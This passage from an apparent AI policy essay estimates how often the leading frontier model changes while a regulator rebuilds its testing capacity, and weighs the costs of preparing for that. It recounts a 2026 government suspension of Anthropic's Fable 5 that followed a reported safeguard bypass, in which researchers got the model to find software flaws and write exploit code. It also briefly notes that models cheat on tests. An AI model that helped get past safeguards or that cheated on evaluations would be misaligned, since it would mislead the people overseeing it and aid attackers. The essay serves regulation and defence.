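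A regulator that needed 18 months (about 78 weeks) to take testing back would see about 11 changes of leader before it finished, at one every seven weeks. The average suits this calculation better than the median, but here both are seven weeks. The first 16 of those leaders held the top for a total of 784 days, an average of 49 days each.

The result depends on how long the reversal takes and how fast the models change. The table shows roughly how many times the leader changes.

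| Reversal time | New leader every 3.5 weeks | Every 7 weeks, as observed | Every 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 months | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 months | 22 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 years | 45 | 22 | 11 |

The slowest column is based on the 14-week lead held by OpenAI's o1, the longest since GPT-4's. If leads had lasted as long as GPT-4's, the lead would have changed only once or twice during an 18-month reversal.

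These numbers overstate how much catching up a regulator would have to do. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also counts models, not companies, so a lab that beats its own leading model adds to the total. Counting only clear improvements would lengthen some of the leads moderately. The index also does not measure danger. A new leader does not automatically make a test useless, since a regulator can use a good hacking test on ten models in a row if none of them solves most of the tasks.

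Eighteen months would still be long enough for a regulator's tests to become outdated. If a regulator had decided to take testing back when o1 took the lead in December 2024, it would have been ready in mid-June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro was leading. Tests designed for o1 might have been too easy by then, and staff would have had to learn how a different kind of model cheats. The regulator should therefore write its final tests shortly before it starts testing, and spend the earlier months on things that stay useful for longer, such as secure computers and legal access.

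### Stopping a model without testing it

A regulator can sometimes act without waiting for testers. To stop a model, it needs legal authority and a way to make the developer obey. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a government can stop a model.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

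The order was an export control. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

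Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

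Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Staff at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The filter also blocks more harmless requests. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for cyber defence.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

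Neither Lutnick's statement nor Anthropic's account names a test that Fable 5 had to pass. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. The company has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, each way around the safeguards would be scored on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

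In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion about the missing standard. He argued that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials in charge. Until there was a standard, he wrote, a lab that asked to release a model would always be told "no". Ball had helped write the administration's AI plan as a White House staffer and was about to join OpenAI, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. OpenAI had an interest in the question because the government had also asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. Ball said the essay did not represent OpenAI's views.

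Ball and Anthropic both had reasons to criticise the suspension, but no official account contradicts what they say about the standard. It is harder to judge whether the suspension prevented any harm. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could have got the same help from models that remained on sale. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the government has not published its own evidence.

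Export controls were also a poor fit for a safety problem. They applied to foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American attacker could have kept using Fable 5. The order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using either model inside the company.

The case shows why a regulator needs more than the power to stop a model. A single letter was enough to take Fable 5 off the market, but officials needed evidence to decide whether it could return. CAISI was small but had experienced testers. A regulator without them would have had to take the lab's word, negotiate or keep the model off the market indefinitely. A law on emergency stops should therefore specify which danger justifies a stop and which test would end it, and require written reasons within days.

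### What would shorten the wait, and what it would cost

A regulator can prepare some parts of a reversal in advance. The table applies this to the 18-month example, assuming that standby staff could start within a month and that updating stored tests would take a month. Yearly practice would cut the time needed for the proof from three months to one.

| What the regulator has ready | Authority | Hiring | Tools | Proof | Total | Changes of leader |
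|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 months | 11 |
| Legal powers | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 months | 7 |
| Legal powers and stored tests | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 months | 7 |
| Legal powers and standby staff | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 months | 6 |
| Legal powers, stored tests and standby staff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 months | 2 or 3 |
| All of these, with yearly practice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 months | 1 |

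Passing the law in advance costs little money and saves six months. Stored tests save time only if the regulator also has staff ready to use them. Having both cuts the total from 12 months to four.

**Step-in rights** let a regulator take over another organisation's operation when a specified failure occurs. Britain used a similar power on its railways in 2018. In May that year, the government announced that it would take over the East Coast line from a private operator that could not afford the payments it had promised. A state-owned company was running the trains 39 days later. It could start that soon because only the management changed, while the drivers, trains and timetable stayed the same.

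An AI law could include step-in rights, which would let the regulator take charge of a lab's testing team, harness and computers for, say, six months if the lab falsified a result or refused access. The regulator would gain much of the testing capacity the lab had already built, which it could not otherwise get quickly. But the engineers would still be the lab's employees and might resign, or be slow to report something that could hurt their employer. The regulator would also inherit any fault in the harness. It would need some experienced testers of its own to direct the work, and it should expect the lab to sue. Step-in rights are therefore most useful for keeping tests going while the regulator builds its own unit.

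The law should also make every lab and auditor keep a copy of its test records where the regulator can access them. England's building regulator had to start from scratch on 50 projects because it had no right to such records. Secure storage would be fairly cheap, but the copies would attract thieves.

**Held test sets** are tests that the regulator writes and keeps secret until it needs them. At EquiStamp's prices, a hacking test with 20 unpublished flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million to build. If half the flaws became public each year, replacing them would cost another $500,000 to $1 million annually. The regulator would need to try the test on each new leading model, because a test that every model passes no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Each trial lets more people see the questions, so the regulator should use only some of them each time.

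**Standby staff** have other jobs but have agreed to join the regulator at short notice. Employing 30 people full time, at $300,000 each for pay and overheads, would cost the regulator $9 million a year. Part-time contracts for standby staff would cost less, even with paid practice every year.

Fewer people may also be available than a standby list suggests. Much of England's problem was that the regulator, the councils and the fire services all needed people from the same small group. In AI, a university researcher might be on the lists of two governments and an auditor, and all three could call in the same week. The regulator should ask people on its list who else they have agreed to help.

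**A default of no release** means no lab may release a new frontier model while the regulator cannot test it. This keeps untested models from reaching the public during the reversal, but doesn't shorten it. It also gives labs a reason to help the regulator resume testing.

The default could be very expensive. In the earlier example, a lab gained $200 million by releasing a model a month early. At that rate, an 18-month wait would cost the lab $3.6 billion, and a four-month wait $800 million. Spending $90 million on ten years of standby staff looks cheap beside the $2.8 billion difference, even if the regulator needed them only once. The public would also go without the model's benefits during the wait, including its use in cyber defence.

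A government might not maintain an expensive default for long. The EU set a deadline for old device certificates to expire, then extended it when a shortage looked likely. An 18-month ban on new frontier models would face similar pressure from customers and investors, and from officials worried about foreign rivals. Labs that expected the government to give in would have less reason to help the regulator. A wait of two to four months would be much easier to defend, so the default depends on the other preparations to keep the wait short.

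The default should apply to new models and major increases in ability, and existing models should stay on sale unless there is evidence of danger. Labs should be able to fix a known flaw immediately and have the fix tested afterwards, so that customers do not have to wait for it as the residents waited for new cladding. A lab might call an upgrade a fix, so the law should require labs to limit the change to the flaw and give the regulator both versions to compare.

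It would be better to define in advance when testing is "down", because the regulator could be tempted to declare this whenever it was busy, and the lab would say that the existing tests were good enough. The minimum could be, for example, that the regulator has passed its last yearly exercise and has enough qualified testers for each required test. If the regulator fell short, the default would begin automatically, and the regulator would have to publish the date when it expected to resume testing.
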